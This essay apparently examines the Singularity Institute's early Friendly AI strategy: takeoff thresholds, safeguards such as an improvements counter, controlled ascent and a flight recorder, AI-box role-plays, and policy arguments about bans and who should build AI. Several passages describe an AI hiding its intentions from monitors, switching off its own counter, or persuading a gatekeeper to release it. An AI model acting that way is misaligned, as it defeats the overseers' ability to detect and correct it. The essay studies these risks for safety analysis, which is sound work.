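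Starting again also makes sense only if a better method exists. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee Friendliness, and looked for ways to improve the odds while AGI development went on. If they were right, the team would have doubts about its second AI too, and would have to decide whether reducing its doubts was worth ten years.

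Yudkowsky doubted that a team could build an AI first and then make it safe with theory that somebody else had worked out in the meantime. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said he had never had much hope of going to an arbitrary AGI project that was about to destroy the world and showing it results that would make its AI safe. For the results to help, the project would need to have worked with enough concern about safety "from the ground up".

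### The case for having something to study

The AI researcher Shane Legg objected that a project which put Friendliness first would lose the race to rivals. There is a case for building the AI first even without rivals. People learned a good deal about why boilers burst by running them, and a theory of Friendliness written before anyone has an AGI may solve problems that the real AGI doesn't have and miss some that it does.

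Yudkowsky considered a version of this objection at the end of his 2006 chapter. The objection was that Friendly AI matters, but people know too little to work on it yet and would fail or produce "anti-science". He took this seriously. He expected that if a large foundation suddenly offered a hundred million dollars for research on Friendly AI, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to fit and produce a mess of false solutions.

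He replied that much of the necessary knowledge already existed, scattered across fields such as decision theory, evolutionary biology and cognitive psychology, but few people had learned enough of it to make progress. Outstanding work in any field seemed to take at least ten years of preparation. Even Mozart, who began composing symphonies at four, needed another thirteen years to write outstanding ones. Researchers therefore had to start training long before anyone urgently needed them. If they couldn't make progress, they still needed Friendly AI, and should find out how to get into a position to do so as fast as possible.

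This is a good reply to anyone who wants to put off thinking about safety. It is less effective against someone who wants to build a limited system to understand safety better, because that may be the fastest way to learn. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a later post on the discussion site LessWrong, similarly suggests that people building AGIs from heuristics, or rules of thumb, might be better placed than the Institute to develop safety mechanisms for them. The Institute could concentrate on formal theory and share what it learned with them. This leaves open whether they could run such systems safely, but they could study a system without planning to launch it.

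Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, later found the Institute's reasoning incomplete. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He had not found a clear logical argument that building an advanced AGI without provable Friendliness would probably end in disaster, so he had to put one together himself. His criticism went beyond the claim about adding Friendliness late, but that claim has the same weakness. Yudkowsky supported it with an analogy and reasons to expect trouble with particular techniques, but he gave no general proof that a finished AI can't be made Friendly.

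Developers have since tried adding safety late in training on a large scale. Today's leading AI systems are mostly large neural networks, which companies usually train first to predict text and then to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. In *My objections to we're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. According to one reader's summary, he argued that improvements in capability have usually worked well with existing alignment methods, and that this is a reason to expect the pattern to continue.

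That is evidence against the idea that nobody can usefully change an opaque network's behavior once it is capable. It is less directly relevant to Yudkowsky's aim of keeping an AI's goals the same while it repeatedly redesigned itself and nobody could retrain it. Developers who find a fault in a current model can usually retrain it, so their successes come from the period before launch, when the no-retries premise allows as many corrections as they can make.

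## When did an unfinished AI become too dangerous to run?

The no-retries premise concerns launch, so it applies to a prototype only if running that prototype might set off an unintended launch. To reject prototypes in general, the Institute had to add that nobody knows how capable a program must be before its self-improvement takes off.

Yudkowsky had expected the change to be abrupt since before the Institute existed. In the mailing-list post *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that each gain in intelligence either makes an AI efficient enough to sustain the next gain or doesn't, so self-improvement would be either easy or very hard. He put the first bottleneck below human intelligence, but wrote that he was guessing about what would matter most there and was not certain.

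Suppose each improvement an AI makes leads on average to *k* more. If *k* is below 1, a single improvement by the programmers leads to an average of 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in total, including the first. That is two when *k* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. When *k* reaches 1, the expected total has no limit. An AI whose bursts of improvement had always died out might need only one more good change to keep improving itself, and its makers might not know which change that was until they had made it.

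### The risk in switching on Eurisko

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat had taken "a real (albeit tiny) risk" when he first ran Eurisko, the program that rewrote its own rules. He granted that this sounds absurd now that people know AI of that kind was a dead end. But Lenat couldn't have known that beforehand, because nobody had run such a system. Eurisko was safe only because a hard takeoff happened to be impossible, since nothing in its design would have guided what happened after one.

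Yudkowsky compared this with the Manhattan Project worry that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists allegedly put the chance at three in a million before the first test. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller later wrote a paper with the calculations showing that it couldn't happen. Yudkowsky was disturbed that, as far as he knew, nobody had even asked the corresponding question about Eurisko.

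The comparison supports checking for danger more than it supports stopping, since the physicists took the risk seriously and still ran the test. They also had a theory of how heat spreads through air. Yudkowsky had no comparable theory of self-improving programs, and his passage on Eurisko contains no calculation.

He thought the threshold depended on how much computing power the AI had and how well it could rewrite its own code. Neither was connected to how much the AI had learned about Friendliness, so a takeoff could come long before its makers were ready. The threshold would also fall the longer AI took to develop, because more computing power would let a less intelligent AI take off. A program that was safe on one computer might therefore become dangerous on a faster one.

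### Safeguards for each stage

In 2001 Yudkowsky responded by matching the safeguards to what the AI could do. He called this "Singularity-Safing", with the subtitle "In Case of Singularity, Break Glass". In paraphrase, and leaving out his technical names, the stages went roughly like this:

| Once the AI can... | Its makers should have given it... |
|---|---|
| improve itself at all, however primitively | a counter that calls them and slows it down if improvements pile up |
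| get at its own source code | ideally, a recorder from which they can reconstruct any past state of its mind |
| resist changes to its goals | goals that it treats as uncertain, with its programmers' statements as evidence about the right ones |
| understand its own design | the knowledge that fallible people made the design, which may therefore need correcting too |
| reason with any real generality | a tested grasp of why its programmers judge things right or wrong |

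He recommended that companies that seriously expected to reach superhuman AI add each structural feature one stage before the AI needed it. A nonprofit could work two or more stages ahead, and he wanted the Institute to give its AI as much Friendliness as it could use or store for later at its level of intelligence. He thought ordinary commercial systems were unlikely to threaten humanity, "certainly not as of April 2001".

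All this advice assumes that somebody is running unfinished AIs. Some of it requires this, because programmers can't teach an AI that its design may be mistaken until it knows it has a design. The Institute could not have completed the AI described in *Creating Friendly AI* without running unfinished versions of it.

### Controlled ascent

Controlled ascent was a feature that would make an AI slow its self-improvement so that its programmers could catch up. Yudkowsky's simplest version needed no breakthrough in AI. He imagined a program roughly like Eurisko that made about a thousand improvements on a normal day, such as a new rule of thumb or a better setting. If it made 50,000 within 24 hours, a counter would page the programmers, save the program and shut it down. He explained that the counter had to be checked after every improvement because a fast machine could improve a great deal in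 an hour.

A better version would count only the improvements that no programmer had approved. Programmers who had been watching would press a button to approve every improvement made up to half an hour earlier. They might press it once on an ordinary day, but during a surge they could press it repeatedly and let the program run at full speed. If they all went on vacation, unapproved improvements would build up until the program slowed down. Yudkowsky thought an immediate shutdown was too hostile, so the program would stop trying to improve itself when the count reached 50,000 and shut down only if it still reached 51,000.

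He expected almost every alarm to be false, but thought programmers would want to be present for a sudden change anyway. He also listed ways the counter could fail. An AI might take off through a few very good improvements, reach general intelligence within the first 50,000, or remove the counter, mistaking it for a bug. Even so, he recommended a counter for every self-improving program, whether or not its makers were aiming at general intelligence.

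An AI that understood its own code would notice that something had switched off its self-improvement, and might reasonably switch it back on. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to have its own reason to stop. A Friendly AI would improve itself because it expected the improvements to make it better at being Friendly. Its programmers would tell it that too much improvement without outside guidance could have the opposite effect. Once it had improved too much without guidance, the AI would consider further improvement slightly undesirable. In his example, the value of further growth drops from +1000 to −100, and to −10,000 if growth continues past a second limit. The AI would keep the improvements it already had.

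To accept this reason, the AI had to understand that its goals might be wrong, that it could make mistakes and that its programmers' statements were evidence. Yudkowsky also wanted it to believe that it could not yet predict the programmers well enough to do without them. Eventually it would predict them that well, at a point he called the Bayesian Boundary. After that, the programmers could tell it nothing new, so asking it to wait for their advice would be pointless. They would have to make any structural repairs before then.

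Yudkowsky doubted that the feature would add much once a full design existed. An AI that could work out for itself why it should slow down would probably understand Friendliness well enough to handle a takeoff at any speed. The feature would therefore be most useful to an AI that could understand the reason for slowing down but couldn't have thought of it. He believed such an AI was possible, because accepting a justified request takes less understanding than inventing the justification. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent, and he expected the outside world to limit how long one could last. If the programmers had done their work really well, they would have nothing useful left to do during the pause.

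The Institute also published a shorter set of design recommendations, the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which Timelines dates to 14 June 2001. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard (2003) criticized recommendations about how an AI should learn and correct its goals, including one that required it to model the process that had led to its creation. He objected that the Institute had set no rigorous standard for terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", and had left their meaning to the programmers or the AI. His main worry was that rich organizations would define the terms to suit themselves, but the objection also applies to controlled ascent. The approval button recorded that the people who answered the alarm had seen nothing wrong, but slowing down helps only if those people can tell whether the AI is still Friendly.

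### The flight recorder

An AI that had turned against its programmers would have a strong reason to look normal. It might form a plan to hide its thoughts and carry it out before anyone looked, leaving no visible sign of the change. The flight recorder was meant to let programmers go back and find when the AI had formed the plan.

The AI would run on hardware that always does the same thing given the same inputs, and the recorder would store every input with its exact timing, down to individual keystrokes. Programmers could then replay the AI's history and reconstruct its mind at any instant. An AI hiding its intentions would have to avoid detection both by existing tools and by any later invented to examine the recording.

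Replaying an AI's whole life from a flight recorder would take an enormous amount of computation, as much as the AI had used since it began. Humans would have to build the inspection tools without the AI's help, since it might tamper with them. Yudkowsky judged that a flight recorder would do far more to relieve anxiety than to reduce risk, though he thought a project with very high funding should still have one. He didn't expect the Institute to be able to afford one at the start.

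His cheaper substitute was to have the AI help design a system that would write human-readable summaries of its thoughts to a record the AI couldn't alter. This would work only if the AI's wish to hide showed up in the summaries before the AI acted on it. He also recommended frequent backups, which he called common sense for any complex program. So in 2001 the Institute was prepared to run its AI without the most thorough safeguard it had described. That would be hard to justify if every early version might kill everyone, but reasonable if early versions are probably harmless and the money would do more good elsewhere.

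### The code the Institute wrote

In June 1999, a member of the Extropians list asked Yudkowsky whether he had started building his seed AI. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he had been thinking about it a lot. He gave practical reasons for waiting, saying he first had to make sure there would be an internet able to run it and a community of programmers able to write it.

The Institute's main software project was Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky had wanted to develop as a step toward AI. Notes by the Flare Project mention milestones from 1999, so the idea predates the Institute. The project formally launched in July 2001. Flare would store a program and its data in XML, a format that lets people add new labels to information without breaking what is already there. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) quoted Yudkowsky's hope that Flare would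 let an AI examine and tinker with its own code. The Flare Project listed a team of five under Dmitriy Myshkin, with Yudkowsky responsible for specifications and architecture.

Flare was a programming language and couldn't take off, so anyone could work on it whatever they thought of prototypes. The project's overview is better evidence of the plans for the AI itself. The Singularity Institute (2001) hoped to write the first line of Flare in late August, but thought it would probably start its AI before Flare was ready. It would then have to write "at least" the prototype in Python, an existing language. In the summer of 2001 it was therefore planning a prototype, and its only complaint was about the tools.

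Yudkowsky had already ruled out some experiments by then. He considered undirected evolution unsafe and could think of no way to make it acceptable. Directed evolution might work if used with great care, but the Institute had no plans to try it. He based this line on how the AI was built and did not object to running unfinished AIs as such.

The wider refusal came later, in late 2002 if Yudkowsky remembers correctly. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he compared going ahead without enough knowledge to stepping on ground that might contain a landmine. He had already known in 2001 that the takeoff threshold was uncertain, and had recommended a counter. The essay gives no new estimate of the threshold, but his rule for acting in ignorance had changed. He would now wait until he knew that going ahead was safe.

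Some of this has a simpler explanation. When Yudkowsky said he wasn't ready to write code, he may have meant that he had nothing worth writing, rather than that a small experiment might run away. The new rule also didn't force him to switch anything off, since he had no code about to run. And in 2008 the Institute gave a grant that helped found OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket refusal by the whole organization.

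### A known threshold and an unknown one

Suppose a team has written a program that rewrites its own rules for designing circuits, and someone has shown that no program of this kind can take off with less than a million times the team's computing power. Even if the team accepts the no-retries premise and expects a hard takeoff some day, neither belief is a reason to leave the program switched off. The team should not run it on much larger machines, though, and should recheck the margin whenever it makes the program better at rewriting itself.

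Without the proof, a team running the same program cannot rule out that it will take off on the next run. The no-retries premise can support a general refusal to run prototypes only in this second case, because any of them might take off.

Even then, the case for refusing depends on how likely an accident is. If each run has a three in a million chance of taking off disastrously, a hundred runs carry a total risk of about 0.03%. If the team learned enough from them to lower the chance of a botched launch by one percentage point, the experiments would remove about thirty times as much risk as they added. If each run has a one in a hundred chance of disaster, a hundred runs have about a 63% chance of killing everyone. A team that doesn't know the threshold can't tell which of these calculations applies.

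Yudkowsky's later rule forbids running an unfinished AI until the team knows it is safe. But as he described the risk in 2001, the same rule would have forbidden running Eurisko, and perhaps every new kind of self-improving program. Assuming as a safety margin that a primitive program might take off adds little work for designers, because a counter is easy to add. But if the team refuses to run the program on that assumption, it loses whatever the experiment would have taught.

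The best evidence for setting a limit would have been a theory like the one that reassured the physicists, able to predict from a program's design and hardware whether its improvements would die out. Nobody had such a theory. Eurisko was the nearest thing to a relevant experiment, and even its achievements were open to question. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a later LessWrong post, raised the possibility that Eurisko was a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people. The post proposed an open-source reconstruction, which would have been a sensible way to find out how far Eurisko had been from a takeoff. Under a strict rule against running prototypes, however, the reconstruction would have needed a safety argument first.

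A team could also have measured how long bursts of improvement lasted. In the simple model above, an average burst of ten improvements would mean that *k* had reached 0.9, and the team could stop there. But a single discovery might raise *k* from 0.5 to 1.2. The improvements counter would then be the last defense, and it would fail if the AI outgrew it within the first 50,000 improvements.

Yudkowsky had described another way to learn from near misses, for a project that insisted on evolving its AIs. The AIs would screen each new generation twice for damage to its Friendliness, first with a tenth of the available computing power and then with all of it. If the first screen ever missed any damage, the project should abandon the method as unsafe, even if the second screen caught it. He expected the second screen to catch a thousand failures that the first had missed for every one that got past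 both. The same approach could set a limit for prototypes if small runaway bursts were much more common than large ones, but his 1998 argument gave him reason to doubt that they would be.

One reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* suggested building powerful logic engines and programs that design hardware, but without general intelligence. This would avoid the problem if people could reliably tell which programs were general. Yudkowsky had worried in 2001 that a primitive AI might contain a part that could in principle perform any computation, and that a mind might arise there in a form its makers hadn't planned.

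He also did not think that isolating an AI would make up for misjudging the threshold. He wrote that an unFriendly AI of superhuman intelligence would probably be a total loss for humanity even if it were kept in a basement with no internet connection and only a text terminal. According to Timelines, he tested part of this claim in March and July 2002 by playing an AI that tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, and he succeeded both times. Two role-playing games are weak evidence about a real superintelligence, and weaker still about a prototype that can barely improve its own rules. But they do suggest that a team relying on isolation should worry about its own members releasing the AI, as well as about the AI breaking out.

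## Why did the Institute decide to build Friendly AI itself?

Yudkowsky granted that trying to build a Friendly AI was dangerous, but he thought the alternatives were worse, so he wanted Friendly AI to arrive sooner. He argued this in "Policy Implications", the last main chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. He was responding to the objection that if nobody gets a second attempt at the first AI to surpass humans, nobody should build one. The Institute's own fears about late repairs and runaway prototypes could lead a reader to that conclusion.

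### Choosing the smaller risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had coined the term "existential risk" for dangers that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. He had ranked eleven sudden ways this could happen by probability, and a badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. Yudkowsky worried that people unused to thinking about such dangers would find them all equally unacceptable and so choose badly between them.

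In his example, one option carries a definite 20% risk of disaster. The other has an alleged 5% chance of escaping all risk and a 95% chance of ending in a 90% risk. People who can't bear any risk may prefer the second option because it offers some hope of complete safety. But its total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, more than four times as high.

The arithmetic is right, but the numbers are invented and Yudkowsky did not link them to particular policies. If we apply them to AI, 20% would be the risk of building a Friendly AI, 5% the chance that a ban works, and 90% the danger if the ban fails. A ban would then need about a 78% chance of success to be the safer choice.

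The example also assumes that a failed ban makes things worse. If people try to ban AI, fail, and can still build a Friendly AI at the original 20% risk, their total risk is 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%, so trying the ban was slightly better than not trying. The risk reaches 85.5% only if the failed attempt removes the safer option, and Yudkowsky gave several reasons to think it would.

### Why not ban AI or regulate it?

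In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* magazine for relinquishment, a decision by society not to develop a technology at all. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's repeated use of "we". If humanity were united enough to give up AI, he wrote, it could more easily end world hunger.

He distinguished AI from technologies such as cloning, which change society only if many people use them. A ban that keeps cloning rare and expensive has largely worked. A ban on AI would have to stop everyone, because one success anywhere would be enough. Even if most governments agreed, computing power would keep growing and would bring AI within reach of uncooperative countries, then smaller factions, then "a lone hacker in a basement". He wanted people who proposed stopping the growth of computing power to rid the world of nuclear weapons first, as a test, since those weapons have few or no civilian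 uses.

A failed ban would also do harm by stopping academics from spreading the theory of Friendly AI, driving AI projects out of public view and giving the lead to groups that cared less about safety. It would slow AI research more than it slowed progress in computer hardware, so by the time AI arrived, it would be easier to build carelessly. These effects could turn a 20% risk into a much larger one.

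This is a strong argument against a ban whose supporters make no plans for its failure. Yudkowsky expected supporters of relinquishment to make no such plans, because he thought they were flinching from the danger rather than comparing risks. But a supporter could fund research on Friendliness during the ban in case it failed. Yudkowsky recognized that a ban might delay AI by a few years, but he thought the delay wasn't worth letting an uncooperative country or faction develop AI first. He didn't estimate what safety researchers could do with the extra time.

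He argued against regulation in more detail. Every proposal he had heard for a compulsory design feature involved something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like Asimov's laws. He expected legislators to find such rules reassuring and to see loopholes in the features he relied on, including the AI's ability to modify itself and its treatment of programmers' statements as evidence rather than commands.

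Even a correct theory would be hard to enforce by law. The Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology recommended that any self-copying device carry its blueprint in encrypted form, so that a copying error would turn the blueprint into nonsense. An inspector can check for that fairly easily, but can't easily check whether an AI's programmers have deceived themselves about the reasons they give the AI for their moral judgements. Yudkowsky compared such a law to one requiring modular code, meaning code in well-separated parts. Programmers who don't grasp the idea would write code that looked modular but wasn't.

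He did think a review board could help if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board. But the board would also impose its ideas on all the more competent projects, and he expected this to do more harm than good. He preferred to rely on the tendency of the brightest researchers to have the most advanced projects, since they were the most likely to handle Friendliness well.

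In 2001 Yudkowsky had treated the talent of the leading AI teams as a reason to leave them alone, but by 2004 he thought talent and good intentions offered very little protection. When he discussed the possibility of al-Qaeda writing an AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he said he would worry about terrorists once he had finished worrying about "brilliant young well-intentioned university AI researchers" with venture capital. Their AI would be just as deadly, and they were far more likely to finish first. This change in his view made it more important for a careful project to get there before them. It also weakened one of his reasons for rejecting outside control, though he could still have thought that Congress would do even worse.

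### Faster computers and easier AI

In March 2001 a computer chip could perform about a billion operations a second, and that number was doubling every couple of years. Yudkowsky expected this growth to make AI easier to build. He pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line on a graph, far above human ability but slowly falling, with the best current projects as peaks below it. AI would arrive when the line reached the highest peak.

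Faster computers would reduce the intelligence needed to build an AI, but not the intelligence needed to invent a theory of Friendliness, because a faster computer doesn't help anyone understand an AI's goals. In 2001, building an AI at all took more genius than making it Friendly. Yudkowsky hoped that this would still be true when AI first became possible, so that anyone able to build one could also solve Friendliness. Later, building an AI would become the easier of the two, and any good hacker might be able to build one without being able to make it safe. With a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, or a global network a million times as powerful, someone might even create an AI by accident.

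He concluded that the best time to create Friendly AI was shortly after computers became powerful enough. He also argued against waiting because public misinformation about AI had a good chance of peaking at the worst possible time.

The argument is a good reason to study Friendliness before computers get much faster, but a weaker reason to hurry to build an AI. The level line shows only that computing power doesn't make Friendliness easier, and time might still do so. Yudkowsky listed the intelligence needed to invent a theory of Friendliness separately from the intelligence needed to apply one, and he expected his own theory to improve with experience. Ten years of research could therefore produce a theory that nobody could have invented at the start but that a merely competent team could use. Whether the world would then be safer depends on whether the theory spreads faster than AI gets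 easier to build.

He also listed the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary. A team may be clever enough to solve a problem but never notice it, and the graph gives no reason to expect that the first team able to build an AI will notice the need for Friendliness.

### AI before nanotechnology

Nanotechnology had been the Institute's original reason for haste, and Yudkowsky still wanted AI to be developed first. He believed AI was the safer of the two but called this "logically beside the point". His reason was that safe AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI.

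His main reason was that an AI can have a conscience. Even a Friendly AI of roughly human ability could help by working on defenses against nanotechnology and refusing to design weapons. A far more capable one might solve the whole problem. Even well-controlled nanotechnology couldn't do as much to make an AI Friendly.

The order in which AI and nanotechnology arrive can matter more than which is more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 40% chance of destroying humanity whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology has a 30% chance on its own but only a 3% chance if a Friendly AI is there to help. Humanity's chance of surviving both is about 58% if AI comes first (0.60 × 0.97) and 42% if nanotechnology does (0.70 × 0.60). In this example, AI should come first even though it is more dangerous. Raising its risk to 80% would not change the ranking, because both chances of survival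 would shrink in the same proportion.

This argument works only if AI is equally risky whenever it arrives. If finishing AI before nanotechnology meant rushing, and rushing raised the risk from AI from 40% to 60%, the chance of surviving both would fall to about 39%, and it would be better to let nanotechnology come first. On these numbers, rushing is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 17 percentage points to the risk from AI.

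No one can infer from the no-retries premise how dangerous nanotechnology is or how soon it will come. If anything, the premise is a reason to be more wary of rushing. Yudkowsky thought an AI project could take Friendliness seriously without losing much speed, and the comparison with nanotechnology depends heavily on that judgement.

### What the first AI was supposed to do

Yudkowsky wanted the Institute's Friendly AI to become a "Transition Guide" that would develop nanotechnology and later technologies safely and help humanity reach whatever lay beyond the Singularity. The Institute didn't plan to sell it as a product. Yudkowsky thought the AI could quickly gain enormous physical power. If it worked out how proteins fold, for example, it could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn the DNA into proteins. He believed this would be enough to produce nanotechnology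 in about the time the laboratories took to fill the orders.

He expected the Transition Guide to create or become a "Sysop" (system operator), a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. Nobody could kill, injure or alter another person without permission, much as nobody can break a law of physics. Otherwise people could do as they liked. In one version, everyone alive would be offered a six-billionth share of the Solar System and the chance to move their mind into a computer, or could stay on Earth.

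To explain why he preferred one operating system to many, Yudkowsky imagined each new superintelligence running a separate community under its own rules. Most of these AIs might be good, but if people kept creating them, one would eventually be an aggressor and consume everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. He compared this to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades appears. If every community had perfect defenses, though, nobody outside could stop a cruel one from torturing its own inhabitants.

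In this story, the outcome depends on which kind of AI arrives first. An unFriendly AI may kill everyone, while a Friendly one can stop the unFriendly AIs that people might build later. The no-retries premise covers only the danger from an unFriendly AI. If the first AI were Friendly but couldn't restrain its successors, humanity would still have to survive each later launch. So the Institute also had to assume that a Friendly AI would be able and willing to protect people from all later AIs.

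Yudkowsky thought the AI would be able to outpace its rivals because he forecast a hard takeoff. If it went from human level to superintelligence in hours, they would have no time to catch up. He had less support for his view of what the AI should do with its power. He argued that humans fear power because they evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI need not have that tendency. He therefore saw no good reason why a Transition Guide shouldn't gain as much power as it could, as fast as it could, though he wrote that this depended strictly on corruption by power being a human trait. His argument about evolution is plausible, but nobody had built a mind on which to test it.

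A designer can assume a hard takeoff as a safety margin, since an AI designed as if it will gain absolute power will probably be safer. But a strategist who makes the same assumption will put everything into producing the first AI and neglect whatever would help if several AIs of similar strength had to coexist. That is a good strategy if a decisive first AI is likely, but a poor one if it is a remote possibility.

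### Who gave the programmers this power?

Yudkowsky objected to regulation partly because the principle "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" works badly as a social process, since it breaks down as soon as someone else makes the same demand. A critic could raise much the same objection to the Institute, a small charity that planned to create an operating system for the Solar System without consulting the rest of humanity.

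In 2001 he answered briefly that the AI, not its programmers, would decide whether there was a Sysop. It would decide from basic moral principles and from facts that humans might not know yet. If it found that people would be better off in many independent civilizations, it would choose those.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky went much further. He proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more say than anyone else. They could switch the AI off before the final launch, but they couldn't steer it towards results they liked. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop it. Yudkowsky arrived at some of these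 limits by asking what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were writing a superintelligence and honestly wanted not to ruin the future, and then trying to follow that advice himself.

This reply is a fairly good answer to the fear that the Institute's staff would rule the world. But the staff would still choose the method for working out what humanity wants, possibly without the agreement of anyone outside the project. Yudkowsky admitted that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". His defense has to be that some programmers will make such a decision anyway, and that most would make it with less care.

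### Someone must build it, and the Institute should

Instead of bans and laws, Yudkowsky recommended selective support, which meant choosing a preferred technology and trying to speed it up. The great advantage of this strategy was that it worked at any scale. A small donation to a research project can do some good immediately, while a campaign for a law achieves little until it has enough votes.

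He described three ways the Institute was following this policy. It thought Friendly AI should come before other powerful technologies, so it had started its own project. It thought every AI project should take Friendliness seriously, so it tried to persuade the others. And it thought its theory was better than any other available, so it spread *Creating Friendly AI* as widely as it could.

These activities rest on different claims, and people can accept some without the others:

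| Claim | What it adds to the no-retries premise |
|---|---|
| Someone must build Friendly AI first | AI can't be stopped, a careless AI would probably be disastrous, and a Friendly one could protect people from later AIs |
| The Institute should build it | The Institute could assemble a capable team, has a real chance of finishing first, and wouldn't make its rivals more reckless by competing |
| Other projects should adopt its theory | The theory works, other teams can apply it, and they will listen |

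Most of the policy chapter supports the claim that someone must build Friendly AI. The weakest part of that case is the assumption that everyone else's AI would be dangerous. When Ben Goertzel reconstructed the Institute's argument in 2010, he included the assumptions that an AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably have a hard takeoff and would probably end up with values that left no room for humans. He thought the argument made sense for anyone who accepted its premises, but he didn't accept them. If he was right that ordinary AGI projects were much less dangerous than the Institute believed, there was less need for anyone to build Friendly AI before those projects succeeded.

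Yudkowsky gave very little support in the chapter for the claim that the Institute should build Friendly AI itself. He did not compare its staff, money or prospects with those of any other project, and he even told readers that they could help through "independent efforts" instead of supporting the Institute. His best support was in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where he wrote that, as far as he knew, no more than one AI project showed enough moral caution, let alone a grasp of Friendly AI theory. He presumably meant his own. If so, an AI built by the Institute would be safer than its rivals' AIs, but this doesn't show that the Institute could build one.

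Suppose that without the Institute's project, the first AI has an 80% chance of killing everyone. The Institute's own AI would have a 40% chance of doing so, and the Institute has a 5% chance of finishing first. Its project would then lower the total risk from 80% to 78%, which would be a great achievement for a small charity. But if competition from the Institute led the other teams to cut corners, and their risk rose from 80% to 83%, the total would be almost 81%, and the project would have done more harm than good. If the Institute could instead persuade the other teams to adopt enough of its theory to bring their risk down to 77%, persuasion would do more good than building an AI.

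The numbers could easily be different. On these assumptions, a team with a 50% chance of finishing first should almost certainly build. But the no-retries premise is the same whichever numbers are used, so it can't determine whether the Institute should build, persuade or do both.

### From 2004 to "Someone" is us

By 2004 Yudkowsky hardly mentioned nanotechnology when he argued for an Institute project. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* still described a deadline, but the main danger was now another AI, built by a careless project. He described success as raising the money, finding the people, solving the technical problems and setting a superintelligence in motion before "anyone else throws something together" that could only improve itself. He wrote that the Earth was currently scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces, at an unknown date, with Moore's Law ticking.

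A correspondent, Samantha Atkins, asked him why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of depending on an AI to fix its problems. He replied that the AI would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". He said that if she saw this as a solution from outside humanity, she could assign the moral responsibility for it to the Institute and its donors. They were humans who had intended to fix things, so in his view humanity would still be solving its own problems.

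In his chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished strategies that need most people to cooperate from those that need only one group with enough talent and money. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was hard, but vastly easier than bringing about global political change. Relying on most AI researchers to behave well could work if the few who didn't were unable to do catastrophic damage. But if the first AI is decisive, a single careless project can cause a catastrophe even if everyone else cooperates.

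This is a better reason for favoring a small, well-funded project than anything in the 2001 chapter, because it explains why wide agreement might not be enough. But it doesn't favor the Institute in particular, which had nothing like a hundred million dollars. The chapter that makes this argument also opens with the warning that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". Someone who took that warning seriously would want strong evidence before trusting any team with the launch, including Yudkowsky's.

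In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues summed up the Institute's work as "research, education, and conferences", with no mention of building an AI. Yet Yudkowsky continued to describe his own job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building it. In a video first hosted in 2011, which later discussions of the Institute's history quote, he gave the reasoning: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The first sentence concludes a long argument about bans, computers and the power of the first AI, while the second is closer to a decision to volunteer. Volunteering when nobody else has come forward is reasonable as long as a failed attempt does no harm.

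That condition came up the same year in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), a debate about the value of the Institute's work between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype. Karnofsky argued that the Institute's work would matter only if there was a hard takeoff in which a computer rewrote its own code. Tallinn agreed that a hard takeoff could take other forms, which the Institute wasn't addressing. But he called all of them dangerous because people could neither correct nor reverse them, which is very similar to the no-retries premise. In the emails that followed, Karnofsky described a program that only predicted the results of possible actions and reported them, as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. The main danger would then be a person who used the predictions to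 gain control of the world.

Tallinn agreed that Friendliness research probably wouldn't help much once such a program existed, but he thought it could help beforehand by making it more likely that someone would build a Friendly AI first. So his defense also depended on the first AI being decisive, and on a self-improving AI being easier to build than Karnofsky's predictor, which he believed.

Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about the team. Karnofsky saw few of the technical credentials or accomplishments he would expect from people trying to make useful innovations in AI. Tallinn vouched for the staff's intelligence and knowledge of the problem, but also said the world needed many more research groups that cared about safety. The need for more groups is a good reason to fund the Institute as one of several, even if another group succeeds first.

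Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei answered that people might understand the bomb so poorly that the actions they associated with defusing it were the ones most likely to set it off. If so, a group that volunteers because nobody else has could make things worse.

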